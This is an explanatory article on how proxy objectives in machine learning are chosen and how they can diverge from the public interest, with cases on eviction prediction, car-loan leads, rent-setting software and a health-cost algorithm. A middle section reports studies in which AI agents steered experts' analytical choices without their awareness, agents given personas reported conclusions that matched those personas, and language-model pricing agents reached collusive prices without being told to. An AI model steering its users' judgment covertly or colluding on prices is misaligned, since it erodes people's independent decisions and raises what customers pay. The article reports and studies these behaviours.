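# Proxy objectives in machine learning: who sets them and why they can diverge from the public interest

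## How an aim becomes a loss function

Machine learning is a way of building software without writing out the rules for a task. Engineers collect examples, choose a number, called the objective, that grades the software's performance on them, and let a training procedure adjust the software to make that number as good as possible. Often nobody can measure what matters, so the objective is a substitute for it, called a proxy. A widely used health-care algorithm, for example, predicted patients' medical costs as a proxy for their need for care.

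Choosing a proxy usually takes several decisions, and different people may make them. Suppose a city has money to help 50 households a month with overdue rent, and it asks a data team for a model that finds families at risk of eviction before they lose their homes. To turn the council's wish into a working tool, people have to settle on an aim, a construct, a target variable, a set of training data, a loss function, a launch metric and a decision rule. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar real case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which researchers ranked tenants facing eviction by their risk of homelessness.

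### From the aim to the training data

The council wants fewer families to lose their homes. By setting aside a fixed sum for rent aid and commissioning a model to decide who gets it, the council has already passed over other options, such as a larger aid budget or lawyers for tenants, and that choice is not reconsidered later in the modelling. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that agencies often use prediction to ration a scarce resource when more of the resource might serve the policy goal better.

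The team then has to define "at risk" by choosing a construct, the thing the city cares about but usually cannot observe directly. This could be the chance that a landlord will evict a family within a year if nobody helps, or the amount by which rent aid would lower that chance. Suppose family A has an 80% chance of losing its home without aid and 75% with it, because a job loss has left it unable to pay future rent. Family B has a 40% chance without aid and 10% with it. Ranking by risk puts A first, while ranking by benefit puts B first. If Y(0) is the outcome without help, Y(1) the outcome with it, and X what the city knows about a family, the risk is E[Y(0) | X] and the benefit, for a bad outcome such as eviction, is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. Liu and colleagues accept that an agency may have good reasons to put the neediest first, but they want it to make that choice openly. The city in this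 invented example chooses risk.

No office keeps a list of families whom landlords have forced out. The team therefore needs a target variable, or label, which is an outcome that existing records contain and the model can learn to predict. The local court records eviction cases, so the team picks "a landlord files for eviction against this household within 12 months".

Choosing a target for convenience seems to be normal. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they had chosen a target. The standard advice in measurement theory is to define a concept and then design a measure for it. The interviewees mostly worked the other way round, trying out what the available data offered and revising as they went. They weighed validity (whether the target captures the concept) against predictive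 performance, simplicity, cost and ease of transfer to other places, and often compromised on validity. One decided whether a project should go ahead by whether its accuracy score reached 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Participants had no such cut-off for validity, and they tolerated more flaws in it when the stakes looked low. Guerdan and colleagues think this is probably because accuracy, unlike validity, can be reduced to one number. Their sample was small and came from their own professional contacts, so the study is better evidence of how such trade-offs happen than of how often.

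In the city's case the trade-off is large. Some landlords get rid of a tenant by changing the locks, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) classes in *Evictions* as an informal eviction because it happens outside the legal process. Others shut off the utilities or offer the tenant money to leave. HUD, the US housing department, notes that such moves often leave no formal record. Gromis and Desmond found that informal evictions were twice as common as court-ordered ones in Milwaukee. The National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC 2021) reported a national ratio of 5.5 to one, from the 2017 American Housing Survey. If these ratios are right, court-ordered evictions made up a third of the total in Milwaukee and under a sixth nationally. Both figures are uncertain, because the Milwaukee survey had only about 1,100 respondents, between 2009 and 2011, and the researchers who analysed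 the national survey suspected that it undercounted formal evictions.

Using court filings as the label also overcounts evictions, because some tenants who are taken to court never have to move. Planetizen's *Lack of Eviction Data Obscures Extent of Affordable Housing Crisis* explains that a landlord may drop the case after agreeing to a payment plan, or win and still let the tenant stay.

For training data, the team collects ten years of household records that courts, clinics and welfare offices made for their own purposes. Families who avoid these offices barely appear. The records can also understate risk, because a family that kept its home only with the help of rent aid looks like a low-risk case. Vajiac and colleagues had the same difficulty in Allegheny County, where they could not tell from the data what would have happened to past recipients without assistance. They also found that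 whether a resident's age was recorded or estimated strongly predicted homelessness. The age field changed when a person used a service, even after the prediction date, so it contained information about the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

### Grading the predictions

Optimisation starts only at this point. For each household the model produces a probability p, between 0 and 1, that a filing will follow. The loss function compares p with the court record y, which is 1 if the landlord filed and 0 otherwise. With squared error, a common choice, the loss over n households is

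L = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²

and training adjusts the model to make L as small as possible. Four households are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Household | Prediction p | Court record y | Squared error on the record | What happened | Squared error on what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | Lost home through the court | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | Stayed | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | Landlord changed the locks | 0.81 |
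| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 | Lost home through the court | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.125 | | 0.325 |

The team can see the loss against the court record, 0.125, but not the loss against what happened, 0.325. Suppose a revised model gives household 3 a risk of 0.7, which is much nearer the truth. The loss against what happened falls to 0.145, but the loss against the court record rises to 0.245, so training moves away from the revision. Over thousands of households, the model learns to assign a low risk to families like number 3.

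Taking an average also makes a choice that is easy to overlook, which is to give every household equal weight, whether eviction would send it to a relative's spare room or to a shelter. Squared error penalizes a false alarm as much as a missed family if the two errors are equally large.

A squared error of 0.125 means little to a council, so when the team asks for permission to launch, it will probably report a different number, called a metric, which can differ from the loss used in training. Allegheny County's human services department could help about 100 people a month, so Vajiac and colleagues trained more than 5,000 model variants and compared them on precision at 100, the share of the 100 highest-ranked tenants who went on to use homelessness services within 12 months. The best models averaged 0.20. Ranking people by how recently they had been homeless gave 0.15, and picking at random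 gave 0.02.

This metric fits the use better than a score for the whole ranking, since the county would never act on the lower ranks. But a single precision figure doesn't show which people a model misses. One of the two best models found 55% of the people who became homeless again after an earlier spell, but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time, who made up about half of everyone who became homeless. In *Beyond Eviction Prediction*, Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues (2024) object more broadly that researchers usually judge eviction models by predictive accuracy, although the purpose is to get help to households. They evaluated their own risk scores by how many eviction-prone properties a theoretical team of caseworkers could reach in a given time. The team reached more properties using the scores than by going neighbourhood by neighbourhood or visiting buildings with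 recent evictions.

The decision rule turns scores into action. Many agencies act whenever the estimated risk R(x) of a household with characteristics x exceeds a threshold t, and the budget often determines t. The city contacts the 50 highest-scoring households each month because it can afford 50. The 51st household gets nothing, even if its score is almost the same as the 50th's, and a family that needs $400 once gets the same phone call as a family with years of debt. Staff may also not follow the rule. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool's suggestions about which employment programme would suit each jobseeker.

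### Proxy error and conflict of interest

The council wanted to find families about to lose their homes, but its model finds families about to face a court case. This is proxy error, the gap between the objective and what its owner meant to achieve. The council would be glad to learn of the gap and could narrow it, for instance by surveying tenants about lockouts.

Suppose instead that a landlords' association pays for the tool and has it built to protect rent income. The target variable is now the rent a landlord will lose over the next year, which landlords' ledgers record almost exactly. Two tenants each owe $3,000. If evicted, the first would end up in a shelter, but her flat would let again within a week. The second could move in with his parents, but his flat would stand empty for four months. The tool recommends aid for the second tenant, which is correct given its owner's aim. From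 the first tenant's point of view, the aim itself is wrong. This is a conflict of interest, a gap between what the owner wants to achieve and what would serve the other people affected. Better data would not close that gap, and might make the tool more effective at passing over the first tenant.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and the model increases political polarisation. Mark is dismayed in one version of the example, and in the other he finds out and carries on. Korinek and Balwit treat the first case as a design problem, because Mark failed to specify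 what he wanted. For the second, they look to social norms, laws and markets. The software and the harm are the same in both cases, so an outsider who sees only the polarisation cannot tell which remedy to ask for.

Neither gap is unique to machine learning. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. A year later the psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more weight an indicator carries in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. His warning is closely related to Goodhart's law. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana, where contractors were paid according to pupils' test gains and taught the answers to items on the test. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, finds similar pairs of goal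 and proxy in science (sound research and publication counts) and medicine (patient health and patient numbers), and compares the proxy in such systems to the objective function of an optimisation problem.

Boettger and Greer (1994) responded to Kerr's diagnosis in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, arguing that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. If they are right, a mismatch between an official aim and an objective does not prove that anyone has made a mistake. Establishing proxy error requires knowing what the owner really wants, and a mission statement may be poor evidence of that.

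### What counts as the public interest

Anyone who says that the landlords' tool conflicts with the public interest must have some idea of what that interest is. *What is the public interest?* cites the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, who calls the notion a conundrum because nearly everyone thinks it is vital but few agree on what it is.

According to *The Standing of the Public Interest* (Etzioni, 2015), many economists treat the common good as the aggregate of individual goods. On this view, the city would add up the welfare of everyone affected under each policy and choose the policy with the highest total. The totals depend on how the city weighs a lost home against lost rent, and the policy with the highest total can make the worst-off family even worse off.

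Another reading defines the public interest as what people would endorse on reflection. The journalist Walter Lippmann, quoted in *Realizing the public interest*, presumed it to be "what men would choose if they saw clearly". Landlords and tenants who knew all the facts might well agree on more than they do now, but no one can observe what they would agree on, so someone has to guess.

Under a procedural definition, the public interest is the outcome of a legitimate process, such as a council vote after public hearings. Korinek and Balwit warn that without a democratic process to correct the error, an altruist who misjudges what society wants becomes a dictator. But majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that, under a few plausible conditions, no method except dictatorship always turns individual rankings into a consistent social ranking.

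"The public interest" here means only the interests of everyone affected by a system, whether or not they pay for it. This includes the tenant whose flat is easy to let, but leaves open how much her claim should weigh against her landlord's.

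## Finding out who sets the objective and what they are rewarded for

Telling proxy error from a conflict of interest requires knowing what a system's owner wants, and in most organisations no single person could say. Executives set a business goal, such as losing fewer customers. A product team turns the goal into a metric, and its members' bonuses may depend on that metric. Data scientists pick a target variable that is available in existing records. If the organisation buys its software, the vendor has usually made several of these choices already, and the buyer inherits them as default settings.

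An investigator can follow this chain backwards. The target variable and the loss function are in the training code. Messages and meeting notes from when the team chose the target may show which alternatives it dropped. The metric is in the launch reports, and bonus plans and sales contracts show who gained when it rose. The same method works for a social media platform's engagement goals or a launch decision at an AI lab. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) lists two more choices a team makes at the same stage, which are the inputs the model may use and the people or cases it will score. These choices need tracing too, because people the model never scores cannot benefit from it.

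### How a car-loan project chose its target

Outsiders rarely see a company choose a target. Passi and Barocas (2019) could describe one case closely in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* because one of them worked as a data scientist at the company for six months in 2017. They call the company, a large US e-commerce and media group, DataVector. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and over 400 pages of notes.

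The project belonged to a subsidiary, "CarCorp", which collects the details of people who want to finance a car but have low credit scores (between 300 and 600) or a short credit history. CarCorp sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers, so its customers are the dealers rather than the would-be borrowers. Brian, the project manager, wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

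Staff had no settled definition of lead quality. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, so they redefined quality as the chance that a dealer could finance the person. That chance varied by dealer because dealers have different approval rules, so the task became matching each lead to the dealer most likely to approve the person.

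For the matching task, the data scientists needed records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, because they had little to gain. The data scientists declared the task impossible for the time being and advised the business team to invest in collecting the missing data.

Both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had. Credit scores weigh heavily in dealers' decisions, but US law bars CarCorp from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without the person's consent. It did have approximate score ranges for about a tenth of its leads, and the business team hoped that machine learning could predict the range for the rest. But different suppliers used overlapping ranges, such as 476–525 and 451–500, so at the business analysts' suggestion the target became whether a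 person's score was above 500. Market analysis and, to some extent, word of mouth indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval.

The shortcut removed most of the overlaps but left the range from 476 to 525, which straddles the threshold and contained many leads. The best models did little better than a coin flip in that range. Free tax data by postal area did not help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but would have had to pay before finding out whether the data improved the model, and decided against it. Two months later the company halted the project.

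The credit-score target was chosen because some data for it existed and because the threshold of 500 saved work. Passi and Barocas describe the result as a chain of proxies, in which a score stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for the person's chance of getting finance, which stood in for the quality of the lead. Their account is consistent with the interviews by Guerdan and colleagues, in which data scientists also tended to start from the data they had.

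The switch could have mattered a good deal to borrowers. Under the matching plan, almost every lead had some chance of reaching a dealer. With the threshold, CarCorp would have recommended nobody with a score of 490, even if some dealers had financed such people before. But matching would have copied any bias in the dealers' past decisions, while the threshold might have led dealers to consider people they would otherwise have overlooked, so Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer. The staff never explicitly debated the point, and an investigator who asked who had decided to drop borrowers below 500 might have found nobody who remembered doing so.

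Passi and Barocas describe a single project, which they chose because the negotiation over its target was unusually visible, but they saw similar dynamics in other projects at the company. The project ended before the model could affect any borrower, so the harm to people below the threshold is hypothetical.

### When an AI agent recommends the choice

Analysts now hand much of this work to AI agents, programs that write and run code and recommend choices along the way. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the human expert still decides what to measure. Three researchers tested that assumption in a randomised trial, which *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin describes in full.

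They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, to evaluate an advisory programme for farms and recommend whether to extend or discontinue it. The participants worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On the way to the recommendation they had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the options:

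- measure success by crop yield per hectare, or by yield relative to operating costs;
- compare farms by adjusting for their starting levels, or by comparing changes over time (difference-in-differences);
- assess all the farms in the cooperative, or only those enrolled in the programme;
- give each farm equal weight, or weight farms by production.

For every participant and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

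Participants followed the agent's assigned preference in 86% of the analytical decisions, against 50% expected by chance. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) notes that the figure was 92% for the choice of outcome measure, the decision closest to choosing a target variable. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial, adds that participants who had already stated a preference dropped it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, and in 6% when it agreed.

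The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of participants recommended extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing it. The estimated effect in the main analysis was 17 percentage points (p = 0.069, above the conventional cut-off of 0.05). But the earlier decisions had already shaped the numbers behind the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

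More than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they were asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Someone who tried to trace an objective by interviewing the analysts would probably have heard plausible reasons without learning where they came from.

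The participants did not necessarily make mistakes. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article on the trial, points out that people can accept a sound argument for a reasonable option without giving up their judgement, and that the researchers had set up the agents to push. An agent without such instructions might have less influence. The agents may even have improved the work. Mediafax reports that three of the 50 participants who used an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without one. However, the 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison is weak evidence.

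Outside an experiment, nobody assigns an agent's preferences by coin flip, so it matters what AI models choose when nobody tells them what to choose. Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic prediction tasks from child welfare, health care and employment. In the child-welfare task, the user wants to predict which children will be reported to a hotline again, to help staff decide which calls to investigate. Staff need to know the risk to a child if nobody investigates, but in these records, as in the city's eviction records, families who received help look less at risk than they were.

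When the request gave no hint, none of the six older models wrote code that dealt with the problem in child welfare or health care. The five newer models did so in 23% of their child-welfare responses, 2% of their health-care responses and 78% of their employment responses. When the request spelled out the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, the success rate rose to 99–100%. The newer models nearly always succeeded when the request described only the intended use and how past decisions affect outcomes. Without a hint, 57% of their child-welfare responses mentioned the problem in the text but did not fix it in the code. An agency that ran such code without reading it could end up with a target that none of its staff had chosen.

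Reviewing the finished report is a poor safeguard. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data but different personas, and the agents reported different, often opposite, conclusions that matched their assigned beliefs. A majority of independent human experts still passed 78% of the reports. Miao and colleagues therefore propose having agents run and log many plausible analyses, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of analysis.

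### Paying people for what can be measured

CarCorp's staff followed the data they had. The economics of incentives covers a related situation, in which people's pay also depends on the data. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider an employee who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the employee's time and attention, a bonus for a measurable task will draw effort away from the others. The employer may therefore do best with a small bonus or a fixed salary, even if the measure is accurate for the task it covers.

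The argument assumes that the tasks compete for effort and that employees will do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested the prediction on 126 workers in Chinese factories (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, 2018). A bonus for each piece produced led workers on a flat wage to make many more pieces, but of markedly lower quality. Workers whose basic pay already depended on output made only slightly more, and the quality of their work did not fall. The size of the effect therefore depends on how the employer already pays people. In a data science team, a bonus for predictive accuracy would give members a reason to spend the week tuning a model instead of checking whether its label means what they think it does.

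George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) calculates how much value is lost when pay depends on a flawed measure. In the model, an employee can take several actions, and the vector a records the effort put into each. The vectors f and g give the value to the owner and the measured credit from a unit of each action. The effort is worth f·a to the owner, who can observe only the measure, g·a. It costs the employee ½|a|², so each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. The owner pays a fixed salary plus b for each unit of the measure.

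1. The employee chooses a to maximise b(g·a) − ½|a|². The solution is a = bg. The measure determines the direction of the effort, and the reward strength b determines only its amount.
2. The surplus, meaning the value produced minus the cost of the effort, is then b(f·g) − ½b²|g|². The fixed salary divides it between owner and employee, so the owner wants it to be as large as possible.
3. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best reward strength, b* = f·g/|g|² = |f|cosθ/|g|, where θ is the angle between f and g.
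4. The resulting surplus is ½|f|²cos²θ. With a perfect measure it would be ½|f|², so a flawed measure captures a share cos²θ of what the owner could have achieved.

If each action raises the measure in proportion to its value, the angle θ is zero and no value is lost. As the angle widens, the owner should weaken the reward, and at 90 degrees the owner should offer no reward. Baker's full model includes random noise in the measure, which is a reason to weaken the reward further if the employee dislikes risk.

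In a help desk example, answering quickly and solving the caller's problem are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1). The owner measures only speed, so g = (1, 0). The best reward strength is 1, and the employee puts in effort (1, 0). This produces a value of 1 at a cost of ½, for a surplus of ½. With a measure that captured both actions, the effort would be (1, 1), the value 2, the cost 1 and the surplus 1. Proxy error therefore loses half of the achievable surplus, and the owner would be willing to pay something to improve the measure.

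Now suppose the owner cares only about the first action, so f = (1, 0), and the effect on the public is p·a, with p = (−0.5, 1). The first action earns the owner money and harms the public by half that amount, while the second helps the public but earns the owner nothing. The measure g = (1, 0) is perfect for the owner, but it produces effort of (1, 0), which has an effect of −0.5 on the public.

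Suppose the numbers are the same, but the owner had started with a cruder proxy that credited both actions equally and then corrected the error.

| Measure g | Best reward b* | Effort a | Surplus inside the firm | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude: (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Perfect for the owner: (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The better measure doubles the firm's surplus and turns a gain for the public into a loss, because it directs all the effort at the harmful action and makes it worthwhile for the firm to offer a stronger reward. A better measure does not always have this effect, since a crude measure can just as easily encourage harmful work. But an auditor who checks only whether a metric tracks the owner's aim would count the change as an improvement.

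Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) that the objective of an AI system is incomplete in the same way as nearly all contracts, because people usually cannot write down everything they want. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what the parties should do in every situation. In one example, a designer rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room and does not foresee that someone will put a vase in its path. The robot loses no reward by knocking the vase over. A human worker whose contract didn't mention the vase would walk around it, knowing that the employer, a court or almost anyone else would consider not breaking things part of the job.

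Law and social norms fill the gaps in a human worker's contract, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can use them too. The comparison with contracts explains why an owner can be surprised by a system that does what its objective rewards. It is less useful when the owner knows about the vase, does not own it and would have to pay for the detour around it.

### Rent-setting software

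RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords software that recommends a rent for each flat. Landlords want revenue, which is easy to measure, so there is very little room for proxy error. Tenants want lower rents, so the software is a clear example of a conflict between landlords' and tenants' interests that doesn't come from proxy error.

*Rent Going Up? One Company's Algorithm Could Be Why* (2022), by Heather Vogell of the news organisation ProPublica, describes how the objective changed landlords' behaviour. One large property company had aimed to keep 97% or 98% of its flats occupied. After adopting the software, it found it could earn more by raising rents and leaving more flats empty. One of the algorithm's developers told Vogell that leasing agents had "too much empathy" compared with computer-generated pricing. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's terms, the agents had been filling a gap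 in their instructions, partly in the tenants' favour, and the software removed that discretion.

The US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. The department alleged that landlords who should have been competing gave RealPage private data about their rents and leases, and that the company's software used these data to recommend rents to their rivals. A landlord may legally seek revenue, but one who raises the rent loses some tenants to the building next door. Fewer tenants leave if that building raises its rent too. By the department's account, the shared software weakened the competition that would otherwise have limited what each landlord could charge.

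The complaint also gives evidence about who set the objective and the defaults. It quotes a RealPage executive who saw a "greater good in everybody succeeding" rather than in competing against one another. It alleges that RealPage made recommendations easier to accept than to reject, for instance with an automatic acceptance setting, and that some features held back rent cuts. According to the department, RealPage had about 80% of the market for such software, so its design choices affected many buildings whose managers had no part in them.

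RealPage denied wrongdoing. It said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and often did, that the software recommended rent reductions as well as increases, and that its critics exaggerated its share of the rental market. It blamed high rents on a shortage of housing. After the settlement, its lawyer maintained that the company's use of private data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

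RealPage and the department announced that settlement in November 2025. RealPage may not use competitors' private data to calculate current recommendations, and may train its models only on private data that are at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, agreed to pay $50 million in a separate class action by tenants. Despite the restrictions on RealPage, software that maximises each landlord's revenue remains legal.

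How much the software added to rents is uncertain. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, 2024) combines records of which property managers had adopted pricing software with rents from 2005 to 2019. Rents in buildings with the software rose more in booms and fell more in downturns than rents in other buildings nearby, which gives RealPage's defence some support. But the overall pattern of rents fitted a model of coordinated pricing better than one in which each landlord maximised its own profit, and Calder-Wang and Kim put the average increase at about $25 a month per flat. In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated nearly three times as much, $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023. Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been with full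 competition, which nobody can observe.

### Pricing algorithms that share no data

The case against RealPage was about shared private data, but experiments suggest that separate programs can arrive at high prices without it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, describes a simulated market with two sellers, each using a Q-learning program to set its prices. Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each possible action will bring in each situation. Each program's only objective was its own seller's profit. The programs had access to past prices but could not communicate.

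Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit the programs reached, π_N the profit under ordinary competition and π_M the profit if the sellers acted as a monopoly. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other. The other responded with a price cut of its own, and then both gradually returned to the high price. This pattern of punishment and forgiveness is what economists look for in a cartel, and it makes it unlikely that the programs had simply failed to find the competitive price. More competition helped only in part. With three sellers Δ fell to 0.64, and with four to 0.56.

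The programs took an average of 850,000 rounds of pricing to settle, so some economists doubted that the result was very relevant to real markets. Language models have weakened that objection. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on such models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went. Someone writing a prompt at a retailer could therefore unintentionally affect what customers pay.

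Field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used it, so they identified likely adopters by sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Among adopting stations, margins rose only at those with competitors nearby. In areas with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software. The increase was 28% in an early version of the study and began about a year after the second station adopted.

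Stations without a local rival did not gain, as they should have if the software raised margins merely by predicting demand better. The year's delay is what one would expect if the programs needed time to learn how their rival responded. But Assad and colleagues inferred the adoption dates and could not inspect the software, so they cannot say exactly how prices rose. Nobody has to have intended the increase, since each station's owner may have asked only for software that improves profits.

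### When profit serves customers

A profit objective can serve the public interest. An economist might argue that shops usually stock what people want to buy because they are pursuing profit. For example, a supermarket that trains a model to forecast demand for bread earns more if it has fewer empty shelves and throws away fewer loaves, and its customers benefit too.

The reply is right if three conditions hold. Customers must be able to go to a competitor, so that a seller who treats them badly loses money. They must be able to judge what they are buying, because otherwise a seller can profit from faults they will not notice. And the buyer and seller, not outsiders, must bear the costs of the deal. In Baker's notation, these conditions bring the owner's f closer to the public's p, because actions that harm people also reduce revenue.

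The market for bread meets the conditions fairly well. Rented housing often does not, even without shared software, because moving is expensive and a tenant facing a rent increase may have few places to go. In the earlier example of a landlords' association, when a tenant ends up in a shelter, the city bears a cost that does not appear in any landlord's accounts. CarCorp had every reason to please its customers, who were the dealers rather than the car buyers. Passi and Barocas note that people who need this kind of finance often know little about their options and have trouble negotiating interest rates, so they are badly placed to punish a dealer who overcharges them.

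Competition can also make a conflict worse. Passi and Barocas discuss financial-aid leveraging, in which a US university predicts how large a discount each applicant would need in order to enrol. Suppose a university has a $20,000 scholarship that would cover one poor student's full tuition. It can instead offer $5,000 each to four wealthier applicants who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of them pays the remaining $15,000 a year, so together they bring in $240,000 over four years. Applicants can compare offers, and universities compete for those who can pay most of the bill. The poor student loses the scholarship as a result, even if the prediction is accurate and the university gets what it wants.

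## Choosing the outcome to predict

A university that predicts how applicants will respond to a discount is at least predicting what it wants to know. A hospital that wants to know which patients need care usually can't predict need directly, because its records include bills but no entry for need.

Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees several specialists and costs her insurer $9,000 a year. The other has no car and works two jobs, so she sees doctors less often and costs $5,000. A model that uses only their diagnoses predicts $7,000 for both. A model that also uses last year's bills correctly predicts $9,000 and $5,000. If a hospital uses these predictions to allocate extra care, the more accurate model gives the second patient much lower priority than the first, while the simpler model gives them equal priority.

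To help the second patient, the hospital would have to change the model's target. The model already predicts its current target perfectly, so a better algorithm or a larger data set would not help. This problem, called label bias, arises when the recorded outcome differs systematically from the intended one. A model that predicts a biased label more accurately also reproduces the bias more closely.

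### A care programme for the sickest patients

Many US health systems run care management programmes for patients with complex needs, offering dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find candidates. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these tools, sold by the health services company Optum. The researchers had unusually full access to its inputs, scores and objective, and could compare the scores with patients' later health.

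The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 White. The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medication and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

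The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the predictions only with recorded costs would have found little wrong.

However, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The difference in blood sugar control alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

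Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to patients' mistrust and unequal treatment by doctors. A model that predicts costs accurately therefore has to underestimate how sick Black patients are.

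To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the gap but is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve, because the swaps relied on illnesses that a hospital can't yet know about when it selects patients.

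For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three models on the hospital's data, using the same method and inputs and changing only the label. One label was avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
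| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but never by more than 4.4 percentage points, so a buyer comparing predictive performance would have seen three similar products. But the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high with the last model as with the first.

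The researchers finished their analysis before contacting the manufacturer, which then repeated it on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. The company found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed only the model's label, replacing it with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

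### The product and its competitors since 2019

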